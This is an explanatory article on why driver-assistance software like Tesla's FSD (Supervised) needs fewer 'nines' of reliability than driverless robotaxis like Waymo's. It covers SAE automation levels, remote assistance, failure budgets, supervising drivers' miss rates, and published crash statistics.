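# Why driver-assist systems need far fewer nines of reliability than fully autonomous cars, and what the extra nines require

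## Driver assistance and full autonomy: who must catch the mistakes

Driving automation is hardware and software that continuously does some or all of the work of driving a car. Most of what people call self-driving is either driver assistance or full autonomy. A driver-assistance system steers, brakes and accelerates while a human in the driver's seat supervises it and stays responsible for the car. A fully autonomous system does all the driving within set conditions, and if it cannot continue, it brings the car to safety without a human backup.

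Tesla's FSD (Supervised) is a driver-assistance system. The car follows a route through city streets, stops at lights and changes lanes, but the driver has to watch the road. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, carries paying passengers with nobody behind the wheel. Its co-CEO, Dmitri Dolgov, said on the podcast *Cheeky Pint* in March 2026 that Waymo had about 3,000 cars and was giving about half a million rides a week.

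Suppose a pedestrian steps out from behind a stopped bus and the software fails to brake. In the Tesla, a driver should be watching the road and can brake instead. The Waymo has no driver, so it hits the pedestrian unless another part of the system stops the car. An error that the Tesla's driver can correct may injure someone when the Waymo makes it, so the Waymo can tolerate far fewer errors.

### The driving task, the fallback and the levels

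The usual vocabulary comes from SAE International, an engineering society that has published a classification of driving automation since 2014. Its *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) starts from the driving task, meaning everything a driver does in real time: steering, controlling speed, watching for and responding to objects and events, planning manoeuvres, and signalling. The task doesn't include choosing the destination or the route.

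The fallback begins when the system can no longer do its part because a sensor or computer has broken or the car is leaving the conditions its designers planned for. Someone or something must then either keep driving or bring the car to what SAE calls a minimal risk condition, a stable stop that lowers the risk of a crash. A system that can drive may still be unable to perform the fallback.

Those planned conditions make up the system's operating domain, which SAE calls the "operational design domain". It covers the roads, speeds, weather, places and times of day the system is designed for. One of SAE's examples is a vehicle that runs only on a military base, in daylight, at no more than 25 mph. In 2020, when Waymo first sold rides without a driver, its domain was mostly Chandler, Arizona, which Dolgov rated as low to medium in complexity. The domain has since grown to include San Francisco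 and freeways.

With these three notions SAE sorts automation features into six levels.

| Level | Steering and speed | Watching the road and responding | Fallback | Operating domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Driver | Driver | Driver | Not applicable |
| 1 | Driver and system, one of the two each | Driver | Driver | Limited |
| 2 | System | Driver | Driver | Limited |
| 3 | System | System | A human who stands ready | Limited |
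| 4 | System | System | System | Limited |
| 5 | System | System | System | Unlimited |

FSD (Supervised) is a Level 2 system, and Waymo's robotaxis are Level 4. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2026), the current edition, has new short descriptions of the levels based on what the human must do. Level 2 is described as "continual driver supervision necessary" and Level 4 as "human driving not needed to mitigate risk". The term "driver assistance" can be confusing, because the 2021 edition uses it only for Level 1, while the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, a carmakers' association, uses it for Levels 1 and 2.

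A fallback starts once something has revealed a problem, such as a fault signal, a blown tyre or the edge of the map. Software that misjudges the gap to a cyclist usually hasn't detected any problem, so it carries on, and only somebody who is already watching can correct it. At Level 2 that is the driver's job, and the driver cannot wait for an alarm. In *SAE revises levels of driving automation* (Brooke and Visnic, 2021), Barbara Wendling, who chaired the SAE committee, says that General Motors' Super Cruise does not guarantee a warning when something goes wrong, which is why it uses a camera to check that the driver is paying attention.

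A human can back up the software in two ways, by catching its errors as they happen and by taking over when it can no longer drive. A Tesla driver must do both, but a Waymo passenger has neither duty, so Waymo's system must itself prevent or survive every failure that a driver would have handled. Whether a human must be ready to take over therefore matters more here than how well the car drives on an ordinary day, when the two cars may be hard to tell apart.

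A product does not cross this line just by improving. Some writers now add intermediate levels to the scale. Thairath Online's *Update on SAE Levels* (2026), for instance, classes Tesla's FSD v14 as "Level 2++", meaning that drivers can take their hands off the wheel but must keep their eyes on the road. Wendling rejected such labels in 2021. A system that does the whole driving task but sometimes errs, so that the driver must keep paying attention, is Level 2.

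An SAE level describes what the manufacturer intends the human and the system to do, and SAE holds that no set of tests could conclusively establish a system's level. A Level 2 driver who stops watching the road is still the driver by definition. The level therefore identifies the person who has to catch the mistakes, but not how many mistakes occur or how many that person catches in time.

### Three harder cases

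A Level 3 car lets the person in the driver's seat look away from the road, but may request that they take over. SAE expects the system to keep driving for at least several seconds after it issues the request. The human can therefore catch some failures. If a traffic-jam feature meets a crash scene that it cannot get around, for example, it can alert the human and hand over. But a person reading a message cannot brake in time for a pedestrian who steps out from behind a bus. Wendling concluded that a Level 3 vehicle has to manage every safety-critical and time-critical situation itself and hand over only afterwards, a rule that she said German law already contained.

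Level 3 software must therefore catch its own sudden errors, as fully autonomous software must, and can rely on the driver only for the fallback. Chinese regulators have grouped the levels similarly. TechNode's *China makes mandatory L3/L4 autonomous-driving standard public* (2026) reports that the final text of the country's first mandatory safety standard for such systems covers Levels 3 and 4 together.

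Companies commonly put an employee in a robotaxi as a safety monitor before they let it run without one. Under SAE's rules, a Level 4 system tested this way is still Level 4, because the level depends on the design of the eventual product, which doesn't include a test driver. This is reasonable for classification, but it can mislead about reliability. When the question is how often the software may fail, a monitored robotaxi belongs with driver assistance. As long as the monitor can brake or steer, some of the software's failures never become crashes, just as in a supervised Tesla, so the car's crash record reflects the software and the monitor together. An employee at the wheel can correct more failures than one who has only a stop button.

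SAE distinguishes two kinds of remote help for driverless cars. In remote assistance, the car receives information or advice when it meets a situation it cannot manage, but the onboard system still does all of the driving. In remote driving, a human elsewhere steers, brakes or accelerates in real time. Wendling gave the example of a driverless car stuck behind a double-parked vehicle, where the only way past crosses a double yellow line. The car is Level 3 if a person in the operations centre drives it around with a joystick, and Level 4 if that person sends instructions and the car carries out the manoeuvre itself.

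Remote driving does not always lower a vehicle's automation level, though. SAE also describes a Level 4 delivery vehicle that breaks down, parks itself at the roadside and then returns to its yard under a remote driver's control. It stays at Level 4 because it had already parked safely on its own. The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026) describes what looks like a similar arrangement. Waymo's ordinary agents advise but do not steer, and only an Event Response Team in the United States, which handles crashes and safety incidents, could move a stopped vehicle.

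Remote staff are unlikely to be doing the work of a supervising driver, because there are too few of them. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports about 70 agents on duty worldwide at any time, for 3,000 vehicles that drive more than four million miles a week. That is one agent for about every 43 cars, and roughly 340 miles of driving for each hour an agent works. Nobody can monitor that much driving, so the agents can only respond to requests for help from the cars.

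This limits which mistakes remote assistants can catch. In AutoVision News' *AVSC Best Practice Defines Differences Between Remote Assistance & Remote Driving*, Philip Koopman, an engineer who specialises in automated vehicle safety, described the dangerous case as a car that should have called for help but drives on, confused, without showing any sign of it. He thinks frequent calls may be a cost problem but are not in themselves a safety problem. The British standards body BSI (2023) excludes any immediate safety-critical intervention from its definition of remote assistance.

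Remote advice can also do harm. In one of SAE's examples, a car stops for a large object in its lane, and a remote assistant looks through the cameras, sees an empty bag and tells the car to continue. If the assistant has misidentified the object, the onboard system has to refuse the advice. According to Senator Edward Markey's office (2026), the seven American operators that answered his questions on this in early 2026 all claimed that their systems would ignore dangerous advice. The office also pointed to a federal investigation of a Waymo incident that casts doubt on the claim.

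Koopman (2026) goes further in *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers*, arguing that all robotaxis effectively have remote drivers and that we should judge whether the car and its helper are safe enough together. He is right that any account of a robotaxi's safety should include the helpers. But they do little to reduce the reliability the software needs when events happen fast. A remote agent can help a car that has stopped at a confusing building site, but can't react in time to save a pedestrian who steps out from behind a bus.

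### Learned driving models and Dolgov's argument

The driving software is increasingly a learned driving model, a neural network that engineers train to turn sensor input into a path for the car. An encoder condenses the sensor data, and a decoder generates the path. The simplest way to train such a network is imitation learning, in which engineers show it recordings of human driving and adjust it until its paths resemble the ones people took. Dolgov described how engineers can start with a general vision-language model, which already accepts images and produces text, and retrain it to produce paths instead. Waymo did this in a research model named EMMA.

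Dolgov brought up driver assistance while explaining to Collison why Waymo does not stop at a model of this kind. His argument follows, with one premise added that he left unsaid.

1. A driver-assistance product has a human who catches most of the software's dangerous failures. (This is the unsaid premise. It follows from what such a product is only if the supervising driver actually does the job.)
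2. The software in such a product may therefore fail far more often than the software in a car without a driver. In Dolgov's words, "the number of nines is drastically lower", where each additional nine in a success rate, as from 99% to 99.9%, means a tenfold cut in failures.
3. A basic learned model, with camera images going in and paths coming out, can reach that lower bar. In normal conditions it drives "pretty darn well", though Dolgov put it orders of magnitude short of what driving without a human requires, because it cannot deal with the long tail of rare situations.
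4. The higher bar is out of reach for a model that has only watched and copied people. It also needs training and testing in closed loop, that is, in a world that responds to what the car does. There the model can try its way through many kinds of situation, and a reward signal strengthens good driving. Engineers call this reinforcement learning.
5. Closed-loop work of this sort needs two more pieces of machinery. A simulator has to generate a realistic world, including the behaviour of other drivers, cyclists and pedestrians. A critic, a further model that picks out notable events and judges how good the driving was, has to supply the reward.

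A company building full autonomy therefore needs the simulator and the critic in addition to the basic model. For driver assistance, Dolgov said that the basic model is "maybe" enough.

On the fifth premise, Dolgov added that generating every camera pixel of a virtual world for every mile of training is possible in principle but very inefficient. Waymo therefore supplements the learned description of the scene with a more structured one that includes objects, roads, signs and speed limits. Engineers can then run simulations using the structured description and skip the pixels when they don't need them. The structure also helps them define good driving and supports additional safety checks while the car drives. Waymo's system is still end-to-end in Dolgov's sense, because training can adjust every layer of the network toward the final task, but it has much more structure than a network that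 only turns images into paths.

Later in the conversation, Dolgov went further and called driver assistance and full autonomy "fundamentally two different problems", but the five premises do not depend on that claim.

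## What a "nine" of reliability measures

Dolgov's claim that driver assistance needs drastically fewer nines is about a number, but he didn't say what the number counts. Nines are steps on a logarithmic scale. If a system fails in a fraction *f* of its attempts, its reliability in nines is

*n* = −log₁₀ *f*

A 99% success rate is two nines, and 99.9% is three. Halving the failure rate adds 0.3 of a nine, so a system that succeeds 99.5% of the time has 2.3 nines.

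In Latent Space's *Physical AI that Moves the World*, Peter Ludwig, chief technology officer of the driving-software company Applied Intuition, said that until about ten years ago a car had to pass a known list of pass-or-fail tests, such as braking for a child who runs out in front of it. Learned models are evaluated statistically, he said, so engineers ask how many nines a system has, or how long it runs on average between failures.

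### Per mile, per trip, per hour

A success rate means nothing until somebody says what counts as one attempt. Take a car whose software fails once per million miles.

| One attempt is | Assumed length | Chance of failure | Nines |
|---|---|---|---|
| A mile | | 1 in 1,000,000 | 6.0 |
| A trip | 8 miles | 1 in 125,000 | 5.1 |
| An hour | 20 miles | 1 in 50,000 | 4.7 |
| A year of private driving | 10,000 miles | 1 in 100 | 2.0 |

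The trip length comes from the figures Dolgov gave Collison, about half a million rides and just over four million miles a week. The distances driven per hour and per year are round assumptions. Every row describes the same car, but its maker could truthfully call it 99.9999% or 99% reliable, depending on the unit. "Five nines" could mean a failure every 100,000 miles if measured per mile, every 800,000 if measured per trip, or every two million if measured per hour.

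These conversions multiply the rate by the distance, which works only while the result is small. The exact chance of at least one failure in *d* miles is 1 − (1 − *f*)^*d*. A car with two nines per mile has about an 8% chance of failing on an eight-mile trip. Over 100 miles, its chance of failing is 63%, not the 100% that multiplication gives.

Companies often quote miles between failures instead, which is the inverse of the failure rate and is easy to misread. Waymo's online safety hub, where the company publishes its crash record, includes an example from a checklist for researchers. One system goes 1,000,000 miles per crash against a benchmark of 750,000, and another goes 500,000 against 250,000. Both go 250,000 more miles per crash than their benchmarks, but the first has 25% fewer crashes per mile and the second has 50% fewer. In nines, the gains are about 0.12 and 0.3.

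### Failures, crashes and fault

A safety-relevant failure is an action or omission by the software that would lead to a crash if nobody corrected it. If the software doesn't brake for the pedestrian behind the bus, it has failed, even if the driver then brakes in time. Other road users can also correct failures. If the car drifts out of its lane and a driver alongside avoids a crash by swerving, the software has still failed.

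Many crashes also happen without any software failure, such as when another car hits a robotaxi waiting at a red light. Waymo's hub includes these because it counts crashes regardless of fault, which the company calls a legal determination. The comparison with human drivers excludes crashes in which nothing touched the Waymo, even if its driving may have contributed, because police records don't count untouched vehicles either. A crash rate can therefore be higher or lower than the software's failure rate.

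National figures show roughly how much fault matters. According to Waymo's hub, American police recorded 5.93 million crashes in 2022, involving 10.53 million vehicles, over 3.2 trillion miles of driving. That is 1.9 crashes and 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles, because most crashes involve more than one vehicle. If exactly one driver caused each crash, the average driver caused 1.9 crashes per million miles and was involved in another 1.4 that someone else caused.

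The right figure to compare with a robotaxi fleet is 3.3, since the fleet's record also includes every crash its cars were in. Compared with 1.9, a fleet that crashes as often as human drivers would look almost twice as bad as they are. The lower figure is closer to how often a driver or a piece of software may itself go wrong.

### How reliable human drivers are

Waymo's hub compares its own crash rates with a benchmark for human drivers in the same areas, and Waymo's rates are much lower. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator, publishes a national figure for deaths. Its *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate in 2025* (2026) estimates 36,640 deaths for the year, or 1.10 per 100 million miles.

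| Outcome with human drivers | Per million miles | Miles per event | Nines per mile | Nines per 8-mile trip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crash with any reported injury | 3.77 | 265,000 | 5.4 | 4.5 |
| Crash with a serious injury or death | 0.21 | 4.8 million | 6.7 | 5.8 |
| Death | 0.011 | 91 million | 8.0 | 7.1 |

The death rate is still falling. In a November press release, *Trump’s Transportation Department Reports Decline in Traffic Fatalities*, NHTSA estimated 1.02 deaths per 100 million miles for the first half of 2026, down from 1.05 in the same months of 2025.

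The rows measure slightly different things. The last counts people killed on all American roads, including freeways. The first two count vehicles in crashes on surface streets in the five metropolitan areas where Waymo has driven most, with extra weight on the neighbourhoods where its cars spend the most time. Location matters because the human rate for injury crashes is 6.71 per million miles in San Francisco but 1.95 in Phoenix, a gap of more than half a nine.

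Police records also miss about 32% of injury crashes, NHTSA estimates. Waymo adjusted the 3.77 figure for this but not the serious-injury figure, so the true human rate of serious-injury crashes may be somewhat higher than 0.21.

These figures are also averages over all drivers, including drunk, tired and distracted ones. In some of its tests, Waymo compares its software with a model of a sober driver whose eyes are on the hazard. That standard is stricter, but it can't be turned into a crash rate because nobody knows how many miles such drivers cover. Even for the average driver, "as safe as a human" can mean anything from about five nines per mile to about eight, depending on the harm in question.

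### Dividing up the failures

A target such as one failure per million miles doesn't tell an engineer what to fix, because the software finds some situations far harder than others. To get from one to the other, engineers can write the total failure rate as a sum over scenarios:

*F* = *e*₁*q*₁ + *e*₂*q*₂ + *e*₃*q*₃ + …

Here *e* is the number of times per mile that the car encounters a scenario, and *q* is the chance that the software fails in one encounter. The failure budget is the highest *F* the company will accept, divided among the scenarios.

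Suppose the total budget is one failure per million miles, which would be about a quarter of the human rate for injury crashes if every failure injured somebody. Suppose also that a car meets a pedestrian stepping out from behind a bus once every 10,000 miles (an invented figure), and that the engineers give this scenario 1% of the budget.

- One per cent of one failure per million miles is one failure per 100 million miles.
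- In 100 million miles the car meets the scenario 10,000 times.
- The software may therefore fail in at most 1 of 10,000 encounters.

That is four nines per encounter but eight nines per mile. A fleet that drives four million miles a week would meet such a pedestrian 400 times a week, and at the permitted rate it would fail about once every 25 weeks.

With the same 1% share, a scenario that comes up every mile needs eight nines per encounter, and one that comes up once in a million miles needs only two. If a scenario comes up once in 100 million miles, the software can fail every time and still stay within the 1% share.

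A single rare situation adds almost nothing to the failure rate, but many together can exceed the budget. Suppose a thousand different situations each come up once in 100 million miles, and the software fails in all of them. Together they produce ten failures per million miles, ten times the whole budget. This is why the long tail of rare situations matters so much to a company without drivers in its cars. Part of the budget also has to be reserved for situations nobody has thought to list.

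Engineers choose how to divide the allowed failures among the driving tasks. If the software fails less often at traffic lights than its share allows, they can allow more failures in handling pedestrians. They can also set separate limits for scraped bumpers and for deaths, since some failures are worse than others. If a supervising driver catches some of the failures, the software can fail more often without causing more crashes.

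### From perception errors to collisions

*MTBF Model for AVs* (Oboril, Buerkle and colleagues, 2022) was an early attempt to do this with real data. MTBF stands for mean time between failures. The researchers, who worked at Intel and its driving-technology company Mobileye, wanted to know how often a car's perception system, which detects objects around it, could make a mistake for the car to still be safer than a human driver.

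A perception error doesn't always cause a collision. If the system overlooks a car ahead that is pulling away, nothing happens. Oboril and colleagues therefore multiplied the rate of errors by the probability that the car is in a situation where the error would cause a collision. They did this separately for errors that understate the danger, such as missing a stopped car, and errors that overstate it, such as braking for an object that isn't there. They then added the two products. The model can also be split by road type and speed.

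They applied it to following another car on a German motorway. They used HighD, a set of 150 hours of drone recordings, to count how often a car was behind one that was braking, or was closing in on one less than five seconds away. They concentrated on missed objects because false alarms mattered little here: the car would have to brake hard for more than a second before it endangered anyone behind.

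| Speed (km/h) | Share of driving time | Share of that time in which a miss would be dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| 80–100 | 23.4% | 30.8% |
| 100–130 | 64.0% | 17.6% |
| 130–180 | 12.6% | 11.5% |

Multiplying across each row and adding the results gives 19.9%. About one serious miss in five would lead to a collision, so perception can fail roughly five times as often as the car is allowed to crash. Oboril and colleagues calculated from accident statistics that human drivers on German motorways have one severe crash per 130,000 hours. If an automated car is allowed one per 100,000 hours, slightly worse than the human rate, its perception system can make one serious miss per 20,000 hours. Oboril and colleagues thought a good target for an automated car was 10 to 100 times better than a human, which adds one or two nines to the requirement.

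Oboril and colleagues then ran the calculation in the other direction, using a published lidar-based detector and 1.4 hours of recordings from Lyft. The detector made three serious misses, which lasted 17 video frames in all. They counted each frame as a separate error, giving 12.1 errors an hour (the paper prints "errors/second", but its figures give errors per hour). From that rate, they calculated one severe collision about every 25 minutes, more than five nines short of a human driver.

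That figure is not an estimate for any real car. The calculation used an academic detector that found about 90% of objects, treated every missed vehicle as stationary, and combined the recordings with motorway data from another country. Counting frames is also crude, as the paper acknowledges, because one miss lasting 500 frames is very different from 100 misses lasting five frames each.

More seriously, the model treats errors and dangerous situations as independent, although heavy rain, for example, could make both more likely. If all the misses fell in the dangerous fifth of driving time, the car would crash five times as often as the model predicts. A budget by scenario avoids this problem because it counts failures only among the encounters, but testers then have to find or stage enough of them.

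The model also covers only perception, because Oboril and colleagues assumed that a set of formal safety rules would catch planning errors. A learned driving model that turns images directly into a path may never produce a list of detected objects, so there may be no separate perception errors to count. For such a model, it makes more sense to measure failures of the driving as a whole, scenario by scenario.

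### What each nine costs

Dolgov told Collison that a standard rule of thumb in engineering is that "every next nine takes 10x more". He made the same point in a talk at the start-up programme Y Combinator, where he spoke of an "exponential ladder of nines", according to Electrek's *Waymo CEO explains why Tesla’s camera-only self-driving falls short*.

Andrej Karpathy, who led Tesla's self-driving work from 2017 to 2022, described a "march of nines" in an interview with Patel, *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*. A demonstration that works 90% of the time has the first nine, and he said the second, third and fourth each take the same amount of work as the first.

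The two rules give very different estimates of the work required. Say a system has three nines and needs six, and the third nine took one unit of work. Under Dolgov's rule, the next three would take 10, 100 and 1,000 units, or 1,110 in all. Under Karpathy's, they would take three in all. Under Dolgov's rule, the last nine always takes about 90% of the total work, so a company that is one nine short still has most of its work to do.

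Karpathy's evidence is his five years at Tesla, in which he thought the company got through "maybe three nines or two nines", or about one every two years. He didn't say what unit the nines were measured over, and they came from a product with a human at the wheel, so they are weak evidence about the later nines that a driverless car needs. Dolgov has worked on those later nines, but he offered only a rule of thumb, without measurements.

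Research on learned driving models offers some indirect evidence. *Data Scaling Laws for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) explains that a model's error on recordings held back from training tends to follow a power law in the amount of training data. If the failure rate behaved the same way, it would be proportional to *x*^(−*a*), where *x* is the amount of data and *a* is a constant, and each nine would multiply the data needed by 10^(1/*a*). That multiplier is ten when *a* = 1, which matches Dolgov's factor, about three when *a* = 2, and a hundred when *a* = 0.5. For Karpathy's rule to hold, the failure rate would have to fall exponentially, with each equal addition of data removing the same fraction of the remaining failures.

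Two other studies come closer to measuring failures on the road than tests of error on recordings do. *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (2025), a technical report from Waymo, found a power law between training computation and the model's error in predicting how road users will move. As its predictions improved, the model also drove better in a simulation that responded to its actions. According to the report, the power law may arise partly because models need more data to learn the less common kinds of driving. This fits the long tail, where each further fix removes a smaller share of the remaining failures once the frequent causes are gone.

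*What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (2026) comes nearer still. It plots collisions in closed-loop simulation against the amount of training data for models that imitate recorded driving. Power laws fitted well for most types of manoeuvre. Reversing was an exception because it was rare and its results were erratic, with no collisions above 5,000 training scenes. Zero collisions in a small sample could mean three nines of reliability or seven. Extending these curves to one failure in a million miles raises the same problem, because nobody has checked that they keep their shape that far out.

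In his Y Combinator talk, Dolgov warned that with weak sensors the safety curve "flattens out way too early". Neither rule holds past that point, because no amount of further work on the same design will produce the next nine. Dolgov has an interest here, since he was arguing for Waymo's own combination of cameras, lidar and radar, but the logic is sound, because more training won't help if the cameras cannot see a pedestrian in a dust storm.

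For a fixed design, the evidence favours Dolgov's view that each nine is harder to reach than the last, though not his factor of ten. Karpathy may still be right about how long each one takes, because computing gets cheaper, fleets collect more data, and new methods can improve the whole system at once, as Dolgov said of Waymo's large foundation model. If each nine needs ten times as much data as the last and a company's usable data grows tenfold every two years, the company will gain a nine every two years, and each will feel like the same amount of work to its engineers.

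## How a supervising driver lowers the failure rate the software must meet

A driver-assistance car crashes because of its software only if two things happen: the software makes a safety-relevant failure, and the driver doesn't correct it in time. The rate of such crashes is therefore

*C* = *F* × *m*

Here *F* is the number of safety-relevant failures per mile, and *m* is the miss rate, the share of those failures that the driver does not correct in time. A company that has chosen an acceptable crash rate *C* can rearrange the formula to find how often its software may fail: *F* = *C* / *m*.

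Suppose the company accepts one crash per million miles.

| Miss rate | The software may fail once per | Nines needed per mile | Nines saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% (no driver) | 1,000,000 miles | 6 | 0 |
| 10% | 100,000 miles | 5 | 1 |
| 1% | 10,000 miles | 4 | 2 |
| 0.1% | 1,000 miles | 3 | 3 |

In general, the driver reduces the number of nines the software needs by −log₁₀ *m*. How much work this saves depends on how much each nine takes. Under Dolgov's tenfold rule, reaching four nines takes about 1% of the work of reaching six. Under Karpathy's rule of equal work for each nine, it takes two-thirds.

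A supervising driver also lowers the requirement for individual scenarios. In the example of a pedestrian stepping out from behind a bus, which happens once every 10,000 miles and is given 1% of the budget, the software alone could fail in only 1 of 10,000 encounters. If a driver misses 1% of those failures, the software may fail in 1 of 100 encounters.

Somebody who drives 10,000 miles a year meets such a pedestrian about once a year, so software that fails in 1 of 100 encounters will fail to brake for that driver about once a century. If the software fails dangerously once per 10,000 miles across all scenarios, the driver has one failure a year to correct. If drivers miss 1% of these failures, about one in a hundred such drivers will react too late each year.

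The formula leaves out crashes that other road users cause and crashes that drivers cause by grabbing the wheel when the software was working correctly. Drivers also choose when to use the system. Taking over before a difficult junction avoids a situation where the software might have failed, which lowers *F* without any change to the software.

### Failures that leave no time to react

A single miss rate is an average over failures that differ greatly in how easy they are to correct. With a separate miss rate for each scenario, the crash rate becomes

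*C* = *e*₁*q*₁*m*₁ + *e*₂*q*₂*m*₂ + *e*₃*q*₃*m*₃ + …

where *e* is again the number of encounters per mile and *q* the chance that the software fails in one.

Suppose a pedestrian steps out 25 metres ahead of a car doing 25 mph, or about 11 metres per second. The car needs about 9 metres to stop under hard braking, which leaves 16 metres, or 1.4 seconds, before someone must brake. A driver who is in control of the car and reacts in one second can just stop in time. A supervising driver reacts no faster, so they have only 0.4 seconds to first notice that the car isn't braking, although it has braked for every earlier pedestrian.

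Some failures are also hard to see. When a car drifts towards the kerb, the driver can watch the error develop. But if the software has failed to detect a stopped lorry, the car drives normally until it should have begun to slow down, and by then much of the time the driver had to intervene has gone.

Suppose 90% of failures develop slowly and the driver misses 0.1% of them, while the other 10% are sudden and the driver misses half. The overall miss rate is then about 5%, which lowers the reliability the software needs by 1.3 nines, and 98% of the crashes come from sudden failures. For sudden failures alone, the driver lowers it by only 0.3 nines. If the pedestrian behind the bus is one of these cases, the software can be allowed to fail in 1 of 5,000 encounters, rather than 1 of 100. A driver-assistance product therefore needs nearly the reliability of a driverless car in situations that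 develop suddenly, but can be much less reliable in others.

Experiments on takeovers suggest that these assumptions are not too pessimistic. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) pooled 129 studies of how quickly people resumed control from an automated car. They took 2.7 seconds on average, though the averages of individual experiments ranged from 0.7 to almost 20 seconds. People reacted faster in urgent situations and more slowly when holding a phone. At 25 mph a car covers 30 metres in 2.7 seconds, which is further than the distance to the pedestrian. A supervising driver should do better, because many of the participants were allowed to look away from the road. But many of the experiments also sounded an alarm, and a driver-assistance system that has failed to detect a pedestrian would not sound one.

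Victor, Tivesten and colleagues (2018) came closer to measuring a miss rate in *Automation Expectation Mismatch*. They had 76 people supervise a car on a test track. The car drove almost perfectly for about half an hour, then failed to avoid an object in its lane, either a stationary car or a bag. The researchers had explained the system's limits beforehand, and reminders kept the drivers' eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel. Even so, 21 of the 76 crashed while looking at the object, a miss rate of 28%. Some of them had expected the car to avoid it.

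If drivers missed 28% of the software's failures, their supervision would lower the reliability the software needs by about half a nine. The rate doesn't apply directly to public roads, because a volunteer on a test track may feel safer than a driver in traffic, and the experiment staged only one kind of failure. But the experiment shows that a driver who is watching the road must also realize in time that the car is about to make a mistake.

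### Attention when failures are rare

The British psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the underlying problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper about industrial plants and aircraft. She wrote that designers think of human operators as unreliable, so they automate whatever they can and leave the operator to watch the automation and step in when it fails. Research on vigilance had already found that when very little happens, even a motivated person cannot keep watching effectively for more than about half an hour. Operators also lose skills they don't use, but they may need more skill than usual when they take over, because something has just gone wrong. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a human to step in, may require the greatest investment in operator training.

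In a supervised car, then, the driver's miss rate depends on the software's failure rate. If the software fails a tenth as often but the driver becomes ten times more likely to miss a failure, the rate of uncaught failures stays the same. In the invented example below, the two changes cancel exactly until the driver misses every failure.

| Miles per software failure | Miss rate | Miles per crash |
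|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 1,000,000 |
| 10,000 | 1% | 1,000,000 |
| 100,000 | 10% | 1,000,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 100% | 1,000,000 |
| 10,000,000 | 100% | 10,000,000 |

The software gains three nines between the first row and the fourth, but the crash rate stays the same. After that, the driver no longer prevents any crashes, so each further improvement in the software lowers the crash rate by the same factor. If the driver's miss rate rose faster, the crash rate would increase for a while as the software improved. If it rose more slowly, each added nine would still lower the crash rate, but by less than a factor of ten.

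Nobody has measured this curve for cars on the road, but there is better evidence that people relax as they get used to a system. For *Disengagement from driving when using automation during a 4-week field trial*, Reagan, Teoh and colleagues (2021) lent cars to 20 volunteers in Massachusetts and filmed them for a month. Ten drove a Volvo that could keep itself in its lane. By the end, these drivers were more than twice as likely as at the start to show signs of disengagement, such as handling a phone or taking both hands off the wheel. The sample was small, and because the software stayed the same throughout, the trial measured the effect of habit more than that of rarer failures.

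Attention can lapse even when supervising the car is someone's job. On the night of 18 March 2018 in Tempe, Arizona, an Uber test car was driving itself with a safety operator behind the wheel when it hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was walking a bicycle across a wide road. The US National Transportation Safety Board (2019) reconstructed the last seconds before the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*.

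- The car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software classified her in turn as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, and discarded her earlier movements at each change, so it did not predict that she would cross the car's path.
- At 1.2 seconds, the software recognised that a collision was imminent. Uber's engineers had built in a one-second delay before emergency action, to prevent needless hard braking.
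- At 0.2 seconds, the car sounded an alert and began to slow down.
- The operator, who had been looking down for about five seconds, looked up roughly one second before the impact and braked just after it.

This was a slow failure of the kind a supervisor should catch. The investigators thought an attentive operator would probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe. They found that the operator had looked down for about a third of the trip, and named her distraction by her phone as the probable cause. They also blamed Uber for doing too little about complacency among its operators. Some months earlier, the company had reduced the crew of each test car from two people to one.

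Carmakers now use cameras to watch the driver, and Tesla has published some of its results in *Article 39*, an evidence dashboard for European regulators. From October to early December 2025, cars running FSD (Supervised) in North America made 513 million lane changes. In 2.5% of them, the car had warned the driver to pay attention during the previous seven seconds, and in 0.6% it had specifically warned the driver to look at the road. Tesla concludes that distraction is rare.

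That is less reassuring for sudden failures. If a driver who has just needed a warning could not have reacted in time, the miss rate for such failures is at least 2.5%, and the driver saves at most 1.6 nines even if everybody else reacts perfectly. The miss rate may be lower because some of the warned drivers will have looked up again. It may be higher because other drivers will have been daydreaming with their eyes on the road, which the camera can't easily detect.

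Two other results in the dashboard favour Tesla. On highways, the camera recorded 0.44 signs of fatigue per 1,000 miles with FSD and 1.34 without it. Before right-hand lane changes, 92% of drivers using the system looked at a mirror, side window or screen, compared with 81% of those driving by hand. The drivers in the second study were Tesla's own test staff, but Tesla says untrained people on demonstration drives behaved similarly. Neither study tested whether drivers corrected a failure, which attentive drivers on the Swedish-led test track failed to do.

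In November 2025 Elon Musk told Tesla's shareholders that the company would allow drivers to text "in the next month or two", according to Reuters (2026). Six months later it had not done so. Letting drivers text would remove much of the protection that a supervising driver gives against a failure like the one in Tempe.

### The crash record of FSD (Supervised)

Tesla publishes the number of miles its customers drive per major collision, which it defines as one that sets off an airbag or another single-use restraint. Tesla North's *Tesla Adds Real-Time FSD Miles Counter With Big Safety Claims* (2025) reports that by November 2025 Tesla had counted 715 major collisions in 3.6 billion miles driven with FSD in North America, or one per 5.1 million miles. The figure rose to 5.3 million miles in the spring of 2026, according to Electrek, and to 5.5 million by late July, according to IT之家's Chinese-language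 report *特斯拉公布欧洲FSD最新安全数据* (2026).

| Who or what is driving | Miles per major collision | Date of Tesla's figure |
|---|---|---|
| FSD (Supervised) | 5.5 million | July 2026 |
| A human in a Tesla with active safety features | 2.2 million | July 2026 |
| A human in a Tesla without them | 855,000 | February 2026 |
| The average American driver | 660,000 | February 2026 |

The last two figures come from Drive Tesla Canada's *Tesla Releases New FSD Safety Stats After Crossing 8.2 Billion Miles Driven* (2026). Active safety features include automatic emergency braking and collision warnings. The Teslas without them are mostly early cars.

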